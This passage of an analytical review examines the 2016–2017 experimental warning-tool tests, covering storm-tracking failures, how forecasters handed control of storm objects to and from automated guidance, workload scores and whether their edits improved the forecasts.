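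If 97% of peaks involve five warnings or fewer, about one in 33 involves more. Those rare peaks matter more than their share suggests because they are likely to include the worst outbreaks. An office can divide the storms among several forecasters, as Norman did in 1999. But an office with too few experienced people on shift would need help from software during these peaks, and its forecasters would have had little practice with automated tornado objects.

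## The 2016 tests: lost storm tracks and control that could not be handed back

After the 2015 test, the researchers favored having the software keep each storm's outline up to date while the forecaster corrected the motion and probability and wrote the text. But tracking failures kept pushing forecasters back to manual work. *2016 Experiment Summary* (Garfield, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes the challenge for 2016 as building tools that would get forecasters past these failures without giving up the automated outlines.

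Nine forecasters from eight offices took part, three each week. They had an average of almost 14 years' experience issuing warnings. In each session, one forecaster handled tornadoes, one severe thunderstorms and one lightning, and they swapped hazards every day. Emergency managers and broadcasters in other rooms used the forecasts to make simulated decisions. The first week began with the 2015 tools so that the researchers could see how the tracking failed. The researchers then changed the tool between weeks, so the nine forecasters did not all test the same software.

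### How the software lost a storm

The tool used a storm object's identification number to link the forecaster's text, motion and probability to the right storm, so the software had to give each new outline the right number. Harrison (2018), in *Correcting, Improving, and Verifying Automated Guidance in a New Warning Paradigm*, explains that the software matched outlines by their centres. A large change in a storm's shape or size could move the centre so far that the software treated the storm as a new one.

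Suppose a round storm 10 km across is moving at 50 km/h, so its centre moves about 1.7 km between updates. Its echo then merges with that of a storm the same size, centred 12 km to the east. The centre of the combined outline is about 6 km east of the old one, even before the storm's own motion is added. The storm's identification number may change as a result, even though no storm has jumped 6 km, and the forecaster's work is still linked to the old number.

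Harrison calls a tracking break justified if it follows a visible change in the storm, such as a merger or a split. He calls it unjustified if the storm's tracking number changed although the storm looked much the same, as happened in many other cases. Better matching can prevent unjustified breaks, but when a storm really does split, someone still has to decide which half keeps the forecast.

According to Karstens and colleagues, a break could mean that the object disappeared, that one or more new objects replaced it, or that it merged with another object the software was already tracking.

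At first, the software did not notify forecasters when it merged objects. James and colleagues describe how a forecaster could edit an object, move on to storms elsewhere, and come back to find that the software had absorbed the edited object into a new one. The forecaster's discussion history was also lost. One forecaster complained of "issued objects being merged into auto objects, and thus disappearing".

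Harrison reports that forecasters' warnings and advisories temporarily disappeared during tracking breaks in 2015 and 2016, which also interrupted the flow of information to the people relying on them. An emergency manager who sees a warning vanish cannot tell whether the software failed or the forecaster cancelled it.

An unannounced merger in effect transferred control without anyone asking for it, because an object that a forecaster had been maintaining went back to the software without its text. It also made forecasters warier of the objects that had not broken. In a conference abstract on the automated guidance, Ling, James and colleagues report that when objects behaved unexpectedly, forecasters spent extra effort watching them and deciding whether to take over. This used some of the attention that the automation was supposed to free.

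### Restored objects and blue suggestions

The researchers changed the tool so that when tracking failed on an object a forecaster had edited, it first put the forecaster's version back on the map and hid any overlapping automatic object that no forecaster was maintaining. Users could still see the forecast while the forecaster decided what to do next. The forecaster's options depended on the type of tracking failure.

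| What happened to the original object | What the forecaster could do with the restored one |
|---|---|
| It disappeared | Leave it in place or end it |
| One or more new objects replaced it | Transfer its attributes to a new object |
| It merged with another tracked object | Transfer its attributes to the merged object |

A forecaster could leave a restored object alone for a while, but not indefinitely. The software could no longer find the original storm in its data, so it could not produce a new outline, and the restored outline would become less accurate the longer it stayed on the map.

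From the second week, the tool also showed a proposed merger or split as a blue "suggested" object. James and colleagues explain that the forecaster could accept or block the suggestion. After accepting it, the forecaster could link the new object to the earlier one to carry over the threat information and the storm's history.

For example, a forecaster has issued a hail warning on a storm and added two notes to it. The storm then touches its neighbour, and the software suggests a blue outline around both. If radar shows a real merger, the forecaster accepts the blue object and links it to the original. The warning and notes carry over to the larger outline, which the software keeps updating. If the echoes have only touched, the forecaster blocks the suggestion and keeps the original object.

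This is very close to what an interdependence analysis would recommend for doubtful matches: the software flags them and the forecaster decides. Forecasters reacted favourably, according to James and colleagues, and had more control over the automated objects than before. But neither paper reports the number of breaks before and after the change or how long repairs took, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

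### Why merging storms produced so many repairs

Karstens and colleagues found that the repair worked well when there were few storms and tracking seldom failed. Forecasters understood the choices without much difficulty and made them quickly. In other events, tracking failed often and at random, and keeping the map coherent became a separate task.

The worst cases were neighbouring storms that were growing into a larger system, because they could merge and split several times before finally becoming one. Each merger or split broke the tracking, and the forecaster had to repair it. A forecaster who correctly transferred the text to the merged object at 4:20 might have to choose between two halves at 4:24 and repair another merger at 4:28.

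The way the software defined a storm probably contributed. Harrison explains that ProbSevere looked for peaks of at least 35 dBZ, a measure of radar echo strength, and expanded an outline around each peak until it covered at least 20 square kilometres. If two peaks were close together, a small change in the echo between them could determine whether the software drew one outline or two, even though a forecaster might see a single cluster throughout.

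More reliable tracking would have removed some of this work, and Harrison wrote a program for the following year's test that corrected many unjustified breaks in the storm tracks. For the remaining work, the forecaster needed a way to postpone the question, perhaps by treating the whole cluster as one object until the storms settled. A forecaster could do something similar by outlining the cluster manually, but would then have to maintain the outline.

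### Control that went only one way

James and colleagues report that in the 2016 tests, the software could not resume control of an attribute once a forecaster had taken it over. The forecaster had to maintain the attribute until the object expired, the forecaster ended the object, or the session finished. A forecaster who drew an object from scratch was responsible for all of it for as long as it existed.

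Because control could not be handed back, even a small correction committed the forecaster to further work. Suppose an automated outline is 3 km too far north and takes 30 seconds to fix. If the storm lasts another hour and a manual outline needs redrawing every ten minutes, the forecaster will have to make five more corrections, for a total of three minutes of work spread over an hour in which other storms may need attention. The forecaster may reasonably decide to leave the error uncorrected.

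The commitments also accumulate. A forecaster who takes over one outline every 12 minutes, on storms that each last another hour, will eventually maintain five outlines at a time (60 ÷ 12). If the forecaster took over outlines just as often but could return each one to the automation after 15 minutes, the average would be 1.25 (15 ÷ 12).

A forecaster could hand control back only by deleting the object and letting the software replace it with an automatic one. This restored the automated outline, but the replacement was a new object, so it would not have included the forecaster's edits. For a storm with a long discussion history, that was a lot to lose just to remove one attribute.

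Forecasters told the researchers they found it frustrating to have to maintain an object after taking it over. James and colleagues also say researchers added a return function the next year, partly to make forecasters less hesitant to take over. They do not report how often forecasters saw an error and left it alone. Screen recordings could have shown this if researchers had marked each visible error and checked whether the forecaster corrected it.

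Forecasters' hesitation to intervene may sometimes have done no harm. *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* reports that forecasters in these experiments had difficulty understanding the basis of the automated guidance and that their frequent adjustments were sometimes harmful. A tool that discourages intervention will prevent some bad corrections along with good ones. But how much it discourages them depends on how long the storm is likely to last, which has little to do with whether the correction is right.

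One-way control also discourages intervention most when the forecaster is busy, because each new commitment competes with existing ones. Ling and colleagues found that in busy periods, forecasters concentrated on the most severe threats and left the weaker ones to the automated guidance. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but a forecaster who had taken over a dangerous storm was still responsible for it after it had weakened, when the software could have managed it well.

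### Conflicting accounts of the "Auto" checkbox

Karstens and colleagues write that in 2016 they added a checkbox labelled "Auto" beside the controls for an object's shape and position. Clearing the box gave the forecaster control of the outline, and ticking it returned control to the software. If this is right, forecasters could hand back at least the geometry, which contradicts the statement by James and colleagues that no attribute could be handed back.

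Karstens and several of his colleagues are authors on both papers, so this is not a dispute between rival groups. Timing is one possible explanation. The first week began with the 2015 tools, which had no checkbox, and the researchers changed the software between weeks, so some of the nine forecasters may never have had the checkbox. But James and colleagues place the return function in the following year's prototype, so timing would not explain everything.

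The papers may also mean different things by a return to automation. The checkbox covered only the outline, so a forecaster who had also changed the storm's motion and probability trend would still have to maintain those two attributes after ticking it. James and colleagues might not have counted this as a return to automation, especially since they group the outline with the motion and duration when they define the levels of automation.

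Karstens and colleagues are probably the better source on whether forecasters could hand the outline back to the automation, because they describe a particular control and how it worked. They also support part of the other account, saying that the tools of 2015 and 2016 were insufficient for moving among the levels of automation. Forecasters in 2016 could therefore probably hand back an outline for at least part of the test, but had no adequate way to hand back everything they had changed.

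### Edits to the outline that the tool did not save

The checkbox also made mode errors easy. When it was ticked, the software controlled the outline, but the tools for changing the shape remained on the screen. A forecaster could drag the outline into a better position and issue the forecast, and the tool would discard the change.

Suppose a forecaster notices that an outline leaves out the southern end of a storm, where hail is falling. The forecaster extends the outline by 4 km, checks that it now includes a small town, writes a note about the hail and issues the forecast. The forecast goes out with the note but without the extension, so users read a warning about large hail beside an outline that excludes the town.

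Karstens and colleagues report that training reduced the problem during the 2016 test, but that only a software change the following year removed it. Training is a poor defence here because it requires forecasters to remember the state of a checkbox while they are assessing hail.

The fault also makes the 2016 figures on automation hard to interpret. When automation was available, forecasters made more than 80% of their forecasts at level 3, where the software maintained the outline. In 2015 they had made about 60% of their forecasts by hand. The change may overstate how much their trust in the automation grew, because a forecaster who redrew an outline without clearing the checkbox stayed at level 3 despite clearly wanting to change the outline. Karstens and colleagues think the design helps explain why forecasters used level 2 so little that year.

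One-way control could have had a similar effect, by making forecasters reluctant to take over an outline they disliked. Forecasters overrode only about 10% of the automated outlines in 2016. Some of the other 90% were surely good enough, but others were outlines that forecasters decided to tolerate, and perhaps some that they thought they had changed. Excluding tornadoes, James and colleagues report that forecasters created only 5% of objects entirely by hand. This shows that the automated drafts were useful starting points, but not that forecasters were satisfied with the outlines.

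### Workload by hazard

Tornado forecasting had the highest NASA-TLX workload, at 58 out of 100, followed by lightning at 47 and severe thunderstorms at 44. The table also gives the scores for the three archived events and how long forecasters worked on an object before issuing an update.

| | Severe thunderstorm | Lightning | Tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software drafted the objects | Yes | Yes | No |
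| Average workload | 44 | 47 | 58 |
| Large supercells, Oklahoma City | 39.2 | 57.5 | 72.1 |
| Merging supercells, Huntsville | 44.8 | 44.4 | 62.2 |
| Scattered short-lived storms, Atlanta | 48.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 |
| Seconds per update | 163 | 189.2 | 302.5 |
| Updates per session | 21.5 | 21.5 | 9 |

For lightning in the Huntsville event, James and colleagues give 44.4 in one place and 57.5 in another. Only 44.4 is consistent with the overall lightning average of 47.

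The paper also gives inconsistent averages for the whole test, 46.6 in the abstract and 49.9 in the text. The second is the plain average of the six NASA-TLX ratings. The first could be a weighted score, although the paper does not identify it as one. For a weighted score, forecasters compare the six dimensions in pairs, and the dimensions they choose more often count for more. This score would be lower than 49.9 if forecasters attached great importance to performance, which had an average rating of only 25 (a low rating means that they thought they had done well).

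A mix-up with a sister test is also possible. That spring, researchers tested the same ideas inside Hazard Services, part of the forecasters' standard workstation software. In *Forecasters' Mental Workload while Issuing Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)*, Ling, James and colleagues (2017) report workload scores of 46.6 for the prototype and 49.9 for the sister test. The 3.3-point difference has little practical importance. Both scores are moderate, and James and colleagues note that their average is similar to the one in a meta-analysis of NASA-TLX ratings from 237 publications.

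Mental demand and effort were the highest of the six ratings, at 64.9 and 63.1. Forecasters attributed part of the effort to finding the same place on two screens, one for studying radar and one for editing objects. Linking the displays would remove that work without changing the level of automation. Physical demand, at 58.6, came largely from clicking through options and opening objects to review them.

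Forecasters' opinions of the automation depended on how well it tracked storms. One forecaster said the automated objects helped to find areas of concern and were generally good on storm motion, which saved "time and thought". When the tracking was poor, forecasters had to take over, and the mental demand on them rose. This happened often with short-lived pulse storms, the type in the Atlanta event, which had the highest severe-thunderstorm workload.

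This pattern fits the idea that unreliable tracking adds work, but there were too few ratings to establish it. With three forecasters a week and one on each hazard, each combination of hazard and event could have received only about three ratings. The severe-thunderstorm ratings for Atlanta had a standard deviation of 35.3, so the standard error of an average of three would be about 20 points, while the three events differ by at most 9 points.

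### Why the tornado score does not isolate the effect of automation

Tornado objects had no automated draft and produced the highest workload, 11 to 14 points above the other two jobs. The test cannot show how much of that difference came from automation, because tornado forecasting differed from the other jobs in several other ways.

A tornado can form and touch down quickly, so forecasters had to examine the wind data almost continuously. Tornado objects were also much smaller and required more precision. Both demands would have raised the workload even with an automated draft.

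None of the three events had automated tornado objects, yet tornado workload ranged from 72.1 in Oklahoma City to 39.8 in Atlanta, where tornadoes were not an important threat. That 32-point range is more than twice the average gap between tornado and severe-thunderstorm workload. In Atlanta, the tornado forecasters reported a lower workload than the severe-thunderstorm forecasters, who had automated objects.

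The step timings suggest that most of the extra time spent on tornadoes went into two decisions. Forecasters took more than 70 seconds to draw a tornado's probability trend and more than 70 to choose between a warning and an advisory, compared with less than 20 and less than 15 seconds for the other hazards. These differences add up to at least 105 seconds, while a whole tornado update took about 140 seconds longer than a severe-thunderstorm update. The comparison is approximate because the average for each step excludes updates in which the forecaster skipped it. Still, even if software had drawn perfect tornado outlines, forecasters would have had to do most of this extra work.

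Some decisions were specific to the 2016 tool. Forecasters had to choose a probability threshold to mark the edge of each warning and a label for their confidence. Many confused confidence in the forecast with the probability of the hazard. A forecaster can reasonably have high confidence in a low probability, for example when sure that a storm is unlikely to produce a tornado, but emergency managers often found such combinations confusing.

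Tornado forecasters may have had some automated help in judging the threat, even though software did not draft the objects. James and colleagues say that no automated guidance was available for tornadoes, but Garfield and colleagues list an experimental weather model among the 2016 tornado guidance.

To measure the effect of automation, forecasters would need to work on comparable tornadic storms with and without automated objects, in varied order so that practice did not favour either condition. The automation might not help, because in 2015 forecasters deleted most of what the software proposed for tornadoes, which also took work.

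### How long a round of five storms takes

Forecasters considered four or five objects a comfortable number to manage. At an average of 163 seconds per update, a forecaster updating five severe-thunderstorm objects in turn would return to each one roughly every 13.6 minutes, in which time a storm moving at 50 km/h travels about 11 km. This is a rough estimate based on the average update times, as neither paper calculates the interval.

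The software refreshed its outlines about every two minutes, during which the same storm travels 1.7 km. It therefore produced almost seven new outlines in the time a forecaster needed for one round.

The tool moves the outline along the storm's forecast track, so the outline is not 11 km out of place by the end of the round. The error depends on how far the storm departs from that track. If the storm turns 20 degrees just after an update, the outline will be almost 4 km away from it when the forecaster returns. With a two-minute refresh, the outline would be about 600 metres off before the software corrected it.

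The comparison is unfair to forecasters in one respect, because the 163 seconds include the probability trend, the choice of warning or advisory and the discussion text as well as the geometry, while the software was updating only its own outline and probability. If redrawing the outline took 45 of the 163 seconds, a forecaster who did nothing else could update the outlines of five storms in less than four minutes. But the text and probabilities, which the researchers most wanted forecasters to provide, would then go out of date.

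Karstens and colleagues also found that forecasts took about a minute longer to produce with the 2016 tool than in the other tests. Subtracting that minute from each update shortens the round to 8.6 minutes and the distance to about 7 km, but the round is still much slower than the automated refresh.

In another respect, the estimate is too generous, because it assumes forecasters spent all their time on the objects. At 163 seconds each, the 21.5 severe-thunderstorm updates in an average session add up to 58 minutes, but sessions lasted between an hour and a half and two hours. Much of the remaining time presumably went on studying radar and deciding which storm to deal with next. If forecasters could give only half their time to the objects, a round of five updates would take about 27 minutes.

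James and colleagues report an average of 5.5 minutes between severe-thunderstorm updates. This must be the time between one update and the next on any storm, because 21.5 updates at that interval fill about two hours, the length of a whole session. Updates to each individual storm were therefore further apart.

Repairing storm tracks would take additional time. If a group of merging storms needed one repair a minute and each repair took 20 seconds, repairs would take up a third of the forecaster's time. The round of five storms would then take about 20 minutes instead of 13.6, and a storm moving at 50 km/h would travel 17 km between updates.

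## The 2017 tests: control that passes both ways

In 2016, a forecaster who corrected part of a storm object usually had to keep maintaining it. For the spring 2017 test, the researchers gave forecasters a way to return that part to the software. As in 2016, nine forecasters took part over three weeks, with one on each hazard. Six emergency managers and three broadcasters used the forecasts to make simulated decisions.

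The researchers also fixed the fault that had discarded forecasters' edits. The tool no longer offered controls for reshaping an outline while the software maintained it, so forecasters had to take over the outline first. Each automated object was labeled with its level of automation. Once a forecaster issued the object, the label also showed the forecaster's name and the minutes since the last update, so colleagues could see who was responsible for the storm and how old the forecast was. For smaller corrections, forecasters could enlarge or shift an automated outline without redrawing it.

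### Six kinds of transfer

Karstens and colleagues sort transfers of control into six kinds. The forecaster overrides the software in three of them and returns control to it in the other three. The level of automation after each transfer follows from the definitions, where level 1 is fully manual and level 4 is fully automated.

| Transfer | What the forecaster does | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
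| Complete override | Takes over every attribute | 1 |
| Geometry override | Takes over the outline, leaves at least one other attribute to the software | 2 |
| Attribute override | Leaves the outline to the software, takes over at least one other attribute | 3 |
| Attribute release | Returns other attributes, keeps the outline | 2 |
| Geometry release | Returns the outline, keeps at least one other attribute | 3 |
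| Full release | Returns everything | 4 |

Forecasters can skip levels. A complete override can move a storm from level 4 to level 1 in one step, and a full release can move it straight back.

A forecaster can reach level 2 or level 3 either by overriding or by releasing, and the two routes carry different risks. Someone who takes over an outline after twenty minutes of automated maintenance has to find out what the software has been doing, and risks acting on a poor understanding of the storm. If the forecaster reaches the same level by releasing other attributes, they already know the storm, but the software may lack information they have, such as a spotter's report of hail. The risk is then that the tool doesn't use what the forecaster knows.

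### Thirty-two arrangements in four levels

An object's five attributes can be divided between the forecaster and the software in 32 ways. The forecaster holds the geometry in 16 of them, of which one is level 1 and 15 are level 2. The software holds it in the other 16, of which 15 are level 3 and one is level 4.

The levels are even less informative about transfers of control. From each of the 32 arrangements, a forecaster can transfer any one of the five attributes, so there are 160 possible single transfers. All 32 that involve geometry change the level. Of the other 128, only the 16 that begin or end full control by one party change it. The remaining 112, or 70% of the total, leave the level unchanged.

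For example, a forecaster at level 3 might control the probability trend and the discussion text. If the forecaster hands the trend to the software and keeps the text, emergency managers then see the software's probability, but the object stays at level 3. A log of levels would not record the transfer. Forecasters surely use some of these transfers far more than others, so the real share of hidden transfers could be well above or below 70%.

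### One storm from weak to dangerous and back

The following invented storm goes through all six kinds of transfer in 80 minutes.

| Time and trigger | Transfer and level | Forecaster holds | Software holds | What could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00, weak storm | None, level 4 | Nothing | All five attributes | Early signs of growth, if nobody looks |
| 4:10, hail core grows | Attribute override, level 3 | Probability, text | Geometry, motion, motion uncertainty | The software's later probabilities |
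| 4:24, outline omits the southern end | Geometry override, level 2 | Geometry, motion, probability, text | Motion uncertainty | Accuracy of the outline between redrawings |
| 4:36, very large hail nears a town | Complete override, level 1 | All five attributes | Nothing | Time for other storms |
| 4:58, storm leaves the town | Attribute release, level 2 | Geometry, probability, text | Motion, motion uncertainty | The corrected speed and direction |
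| 5:06, automated outline fits again | Geometry release, level 3 | Probability, text | Geometry, motion, motion uncertainty | Ground the forecaster had added |
| 5:20, storm falls below severe limits | Full release, level 4 | Nothing | All five attributes | The warning and the storm's history |

At 4:24, the forecaster takes over the motion along with the outline. If the software kept measuring motion from the outline, it could register the redrawing as a turn by the storm. This error becomes possible again with the release at 4:58, because the software resumes measuring the motion while the forecaster is still redrawing the outline. A tool could prevent the error by measuring motion from the radar echoes, or by keeping outline and motion under the same control.

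The geometry release at 5:06 can change the forecast even if the storm does not. If the forecaster's outline reaches 4 km farther south than the software's and includes a village, the village drops out at the next update, and an emergency manager there may conclude that the danger has passed. If the tool showed both outlines before the release, the forecaster could decide whether the difference mattered.

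By 5:20, the forecaster's last probability is 40% and the software's is 20%, so a full release immediately halves the published figure. It may also change the product. In 2016, automated severe-thunderstorm objects were advisories unless a forecaster upgraded them, so a designer who followed that rule would have to decide whether a warning remains a warning after a full release. The notes could also be lost, although the forecaster may need them if the storm strengthens again.

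The forecaster controls the outline for 42 minutes, from 4:24 to 5:06. With one-way control, they would have to maintain it until the storm ends.

A tornado would complicate this sequence because forecasters created a separate tornado object by hand. Releasing the severe-thunderstorm object would not reduce the work on the tornado object.

### Whether control follows severity

Karstens and colleagues observed that forecasters' use of automation depended mainly on the severity of the hazard, and that changes in severity seemed to determine when they needed to transfer control. The invented storm follows this rule, but the paper does not break down automation levels by severity, so readers cannot tell how closely real forecasters followed it.

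Harrison provides some support, reporting that forecasters in the 2015 and 2016 tests generally did not work directly on objects with a ProbSevere probability of 15% or less. In the archived 2017 events, nearly all the storms with a forecaster's warning had a ProbSevere probability above 90%. Forecasters evidently concentrated on the dangerous storms, but these figures do not measure how much of each object they took over.

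Tornadoes appear to be the clearest case of manual control over a severe hazard, but the 2016 and 2017 tools provided no automated tornado objects. The manual work therefore can't show whether forecasters would have rejected automated objects that were better than the ones they deleted in 2015.

Storm severity is only one reason to transfer control. James, Ling and colleagues (2018) report in *Forecaster's Mental Workload While Issuing Probabilitistic Hazard Information (PHI) during 2017 FACETs* that forecasters in the 2017 test had to take over objects when the automated guidance did not follow the storm. This could happen with a moderate storm as easily as with a dangerous one.

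Workload can have the opposite effect. All nine forecasters worked on an archived lightning event from 1 September 2016, when Hurricane Hermine was approaching Florida. In *Do Forecasters Add Value to Machine Learning Algorithms of Cloud-to-Ground Lightning?*, Gregg, Calhoun and Meyer (2018) report that one forecaster became overwhelmed by the number of objects halfway through. For the rest of the session, this forecaster divided the work by location rather than storm severity, working only on the northern half of the area and leaving the southern half to the software.

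Even if severity is a good guide, it can change too quickly for forecasters to act on every change. Gillespie, LaDue and Karstens (2021), in *Tornado Warning Decision Making with the Probabilistic Hazard Information Tool*, analyse what forecasters said aloud while working on two archived tornado events. In one, a Kansas storm produced a 90-second tornado and later two long-lived ones. The third week's forecaster updated a single object for this storm 16 times. Whenever they raised their confidence, the storm looked weaker on the next radar scan, and by the time they had issued a lower figure, it looked better organized. They eventually kept their confidence between 40% and 60% because the surrounding air still favoured tornadoes.

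This forecaster held the object manually throughout. If control had changed with each apparent change in severity, it would have passed between the forecaster and the automation every few minutes. A forecaster could avoid this with two limits, for example taking over the object when the probability rises above 60% and releasing it only when the probability falls below 40%. Control of a storm that hovered around 50% would then not change.

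### What changed between 2016 and 2017

Karstens and colleagues compare how forecasters used the automated severe-thunderstorm guidance in the two years. The percentages below are approximate.

| Measure | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of level 3 | More than 80% of forecasts | Still the most common level, but a slightly more even mix |
| Time to produce a level 3 forecast | Longer | Shorter |
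| Use of the software's current probability | 5% | 30% |
| Overrides of the outline | 10% | 20% |
| Overrides of speed and of direction | 40–50% each | 40–50% each |
| Overrides of the probability trend and of the text | More than 80% each | More than 80% each |

Forecasters overrode the probability trend more than 80% of the time but used the software's probability 30% of the time. These figures are compatible because, as Harrison explains, the 30% refers to the trend's starting value. A forecaster could accept the software's 90% for the present and redraw the rest of the curve, which would count as both a use of the first guess and an override. The rise from 5% to 30% therefore shows that forecasters accepted the starting value more often, but it is much weaker evidence about their acceptance of the forecast as a whole.

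The increase in outline overrides is also ambiguous. Karstens and colleagues interpret it as a sign that forecasters preferred taking control of an outline to enlarging or shifting the automated one. But the 2016 figure of 10% probably excludes some edits that the tool had discarded, so forecasters may have been just as dissatisfied with the outlines that year as in 2017.

At level 3, forecasters replaced the text and the probability trend most of the time and the outline only occasionally. Speed and direction fell in between. With this division, a forecaster's speed can go out of date while the software keeps the outline current. If a forecaster enters 50 km/h and the storm then accelerates to 60, the tool still predicts that it will reach a town 40 km ahead in 48 minutes, when it will actually take 40.

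### Whether the new transfer tools caused the improvement

In their abstract, Karstens and colleagues relate the growing use of first-guess probabilities to improvements in "software, guidance, and techniques". This claim has to be broader than one about transfer tools because the researchers changed several things at once.

| Difference in 2017 | What it could explain |
|---|---|
| Forecasters could release attributes | A more even mix of levels |
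| Outline controls appeared only when they worked | Faster level 3 forecasts, more recorded overrides |
| No probability threshold or separate confidence label to choose | Faster forecasts at every level |
| A predicted probability trend replaced a straight decline | More use of the software's probabilities |
| A new program repaired storm tracks | Fewer forced take-overs |
| Different storms | Almost any of the results |
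| Three forecasters had taken part before | Faster work, greater willingness to use automation |

In 2016, choosing the probability threshold for the edge of each warning was particularly awkward. If a forecaster chose 80% for a storm whose probability would not exceed 80% until later, the tool produced a small warning area some distance ahead of the storm, and the warning took effect only after several minutes. In 2017, the warning covered the whole forecast area by default. Forecasters also stopped choosing a separate confidence label, because the researchers redefined the probability trend as the forecaster's confidence that severe weather would occur.

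Karstens and colleagues offer these two tasks and the confusing outline controls as explanations for the slow forecasts of 2016, and their timings help to distinguish between the three. Forecasters had to choose a threshold and a label at every level, so removing those tasks should have saved time at every level. But the times at levels 1 and 2 were similar in both years, while the level 3 times fell. This suggests a cause that mainly affected level 3, such as the outline controls. The comparison is rough, because levels 1 and 2 together accounted for less than 20% of the automatable forecasts in 2016.

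Even if the outline controls accounted for the faster times, that would be evidence for removing a misleading option, not that forecasters benefited from being able to release control. A tool with corrected outline controls and no release function might have produced the same times.

The predicted probability trend better explains the rise from 5% to 30%, and Karstens and colleagues also consider it the likely explanation. The old straight-line decline would take a storm from 90% to 50% in the first 20 minutes of a 45-minute forecast. Harrison replaced this line with the average of several machine-learning models, which used a storm's recent history and its surroundings to predict how its ProbSevere probability would change. In the archived 2017 events, the median prediction was about 90% at the start and 77% after 20 minutes. Forecasters' medians were 95% and 88%, so the new guidance was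 much closer than the old decline to what they wanted to issue.

Better tracking may also have made automated outlines more acceptable. Harrison's repair program fitted a line through a storm's past positions and extended it to the current time. If the expected position was close enough to the centre of a new outline, the program treated the outline as the same storm. After a merger, it checked whether the storm's expected centre lay inside the combined outline. After a split, it checked whether the centre of one of the new outlines lay within 5 km of the old storm's expected area. A large change in shape would therefore no longer necessarily break the track. Karstens and colleagues report a significant drop in unjustified tracking breaks during the test, but their evidence is anecdotal.

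The storms may have mattered as much as the software. The archived events in 2016 included scattered, short-lived storms near Atlanta, which the software tracked poorly. The three events used for severe thunderstorms in 2017 were all on the central and southern Plains, and Harrison describes them as high-end events with isolated supercells and supercell clusters. When a supercell has an obvious hail core and ProbSevere gives it a 95% probability, a forecaster has little reason to change that probability.

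Three of the nine forecasters had taken part before, one in 2014 and two in 2016, which is enough to affect an average. For example, if the six newcomers had used the software's probability 20% of the time and the three veterans 50%, the average would be 30%. Karstens and colleagues sensibly recruited the veterans to judge how the tool had developed, but they do not report the veterans' results separately.

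### Higher workload in 2017

James, Ling and colleagues report an average NASA-TLX workload score of 53.7 out of 100 for the 2017 prototype, compared with the 46.6 that Ling and colleagues reported for 2016. The forecasters attributed their workload to large numbers of objects, rapidly developing storms, the new lightning task, switching between two displays and the need for frequent updates. As the number of objects grew, they had less time to study radar and eventually lost situation awareness.

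The average workload score rose by 7.1 points with the 2017 tool and by 8.3 points, from 49.9 to 58.2, in the sister test on the forecasters' standard workstation software. The similar increases suggest a shared cause, such as more demanding storms, although the sister test had its own software problems. The 7.1-point rise therefore does not show that two-way control made the work harder, but the scores also give no sign that the 2017 tool reduced the overall workload.

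### What forecasters' edits added

Harrison examined whether forecasters' changes improved the forecasts in the archived severe-thunderstorm events. Forecasters issued 2,428 forecasts for 186 automated objects, an average of 13 per object. He scored each forecast in three versions: as issued, without any enlargement of the outline, and with only the forecaster's change to the duration.

When a report of severe weather came in for a storm, about 75% of the forecasts as issued covered the reported location. The figure was 69% without the forecasters' enlargement of the outlines and 70% with only the automated attributes. Almost all of the forecasters' advantage at the time of the report therefore came from enlarging the outlines.

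Enlarging an outline catches more hail but also covers much more ground. Adding a 2 km margin to a circular outline 10 km across nearly doubles its area, from 79 to 154 km². Harrison did not measure how much of the added area had no severe weather. The probability of detection at the time of a report was about 0.6 in all three versions. The automated version did slightly better at lead times of 20 to 35 minutes, and the forecasters' version did slightly better beyond 40 minutes.

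The automated version still relied on forecasters. It included only storms for which a forecaster had decided to issue something, and it kept the duration the forecaster had chosen. The comparison therefore measures the value of the forecasters' edits but not the value of choosing the right storms, which may matter more. It also rests on only 41 reports of severe weather.

Harrison found the automated probability trends more reliable than the forecasters', but he judged both against ProbSevere's later probabilities. If ProbSevere gave a storm too high a probability throughout, a forecaster who correctly issued a lower one would score worse than guidance that repeated the error. The results therefore show how well forecasters and software predicted ProbSevere's later probabilities, and only indirectly how well they predicted severe weather.

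The lightning event comes closer to a controlled comparison, because all nine forecasters worked on the same storms and Gregg and colleagues also scored the software alone. Every forecaster detected more lightning strikes than the software did, and most also had a lower false-alarm ratio. One forecaster made 12 changes to the automated objects in two hours, while another made 343, or one every 21 seconds. The busier forecaster scored only slightly better on both measures.

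The overwhelmed forecaster who left the southern half to the software had the best combined score. Gregg and colleagues suggest that dividing the work so that humans edit less could work well, but one forecaster on one afternoon is little evidence, and the same person had the lowest detection rate of the nine. The scores also don't account for the size of the objects, so a forecaster could improve detection by drawing larger ones. Still, the case shows that releasing many storms at once does not necessarily ruin a forecast.

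### What emergency managers valued

At the end of each week in 2017, emergency managers rated each part of the forecast from 1 to 10 for its importance to their decisions. All six gave the written discussion a 10 for both tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. Arrival time came second and forecast confidence third. Probability ranked fifth or sixth, although it and the confidence information came from the same trend, which the forecaster drew. The managers apparently found a forecaster's confidence easier to use than a probability.

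When a user pointed to a storm on the map, the display listed all the notes for that storm in order. Karstens and colleagues found this more useful than a single chat log covering every storm, and it often helped managers act before a warning. Forecasters also read their own notes when they returned to a storm, especially when they were busy. The text can therefore serve as a hand-over note, a strong reason for a tool to keep it after a full release.

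The two highest-rated parts of the forecast were the discussion and the arrival time. Forecasters wrote the discussion, but software can more easily supply the frequent updates to the outline and motion that determine arrival time. Level 3 suits this combination well. Karstens and colleagues observed that forecasters who used it could spend the time they saved on additional forecasts or on studying radar.

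They go further and conclude from six people's ratings that forecasters have an "irreplaceable" role, which so few ratings cannot establish. The managers said they valued an explanation of the storm, but nobody asked them to compare a forecaster's text with an automated one. And because every rating was at the top of the scale, the survey cannot show whether a short note would have been as useful as a long one.

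### What the tests did not measure

As in 2015, the usage figures leave out level 4, the storms that forecasters left entirely to the software. Suppose a forecaster works on 10 storms, 8 of them at level 3, and leaves another 30 alone. The chart would show 80% of forecasts at level 3, although only 20% of the storms are at that level and 75% are at level 4. The figures also don't show when a forecaster hands a storm fully back to the software, because that storm drops out of the count.

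Karstens and colleagues name six kinds of transfer but do not report how often forecasters made each one. The slightly more even mix of levels in 2017 could mean that forecasters moved individual storms between levels more often, but it could equally mean that they chose different levels at the start and kept them. Without a count of releases, there is no direct evidence of how often forecasters gave control back.

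The 2017 results also don't show how long a hand-over took. The creation and update times leave out the time needed to notice that something was wrong, and they include writing and other work unrelated to the transfer. None of the scores isolate the forecasts issued just after a hand-over, when a lost correction or a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

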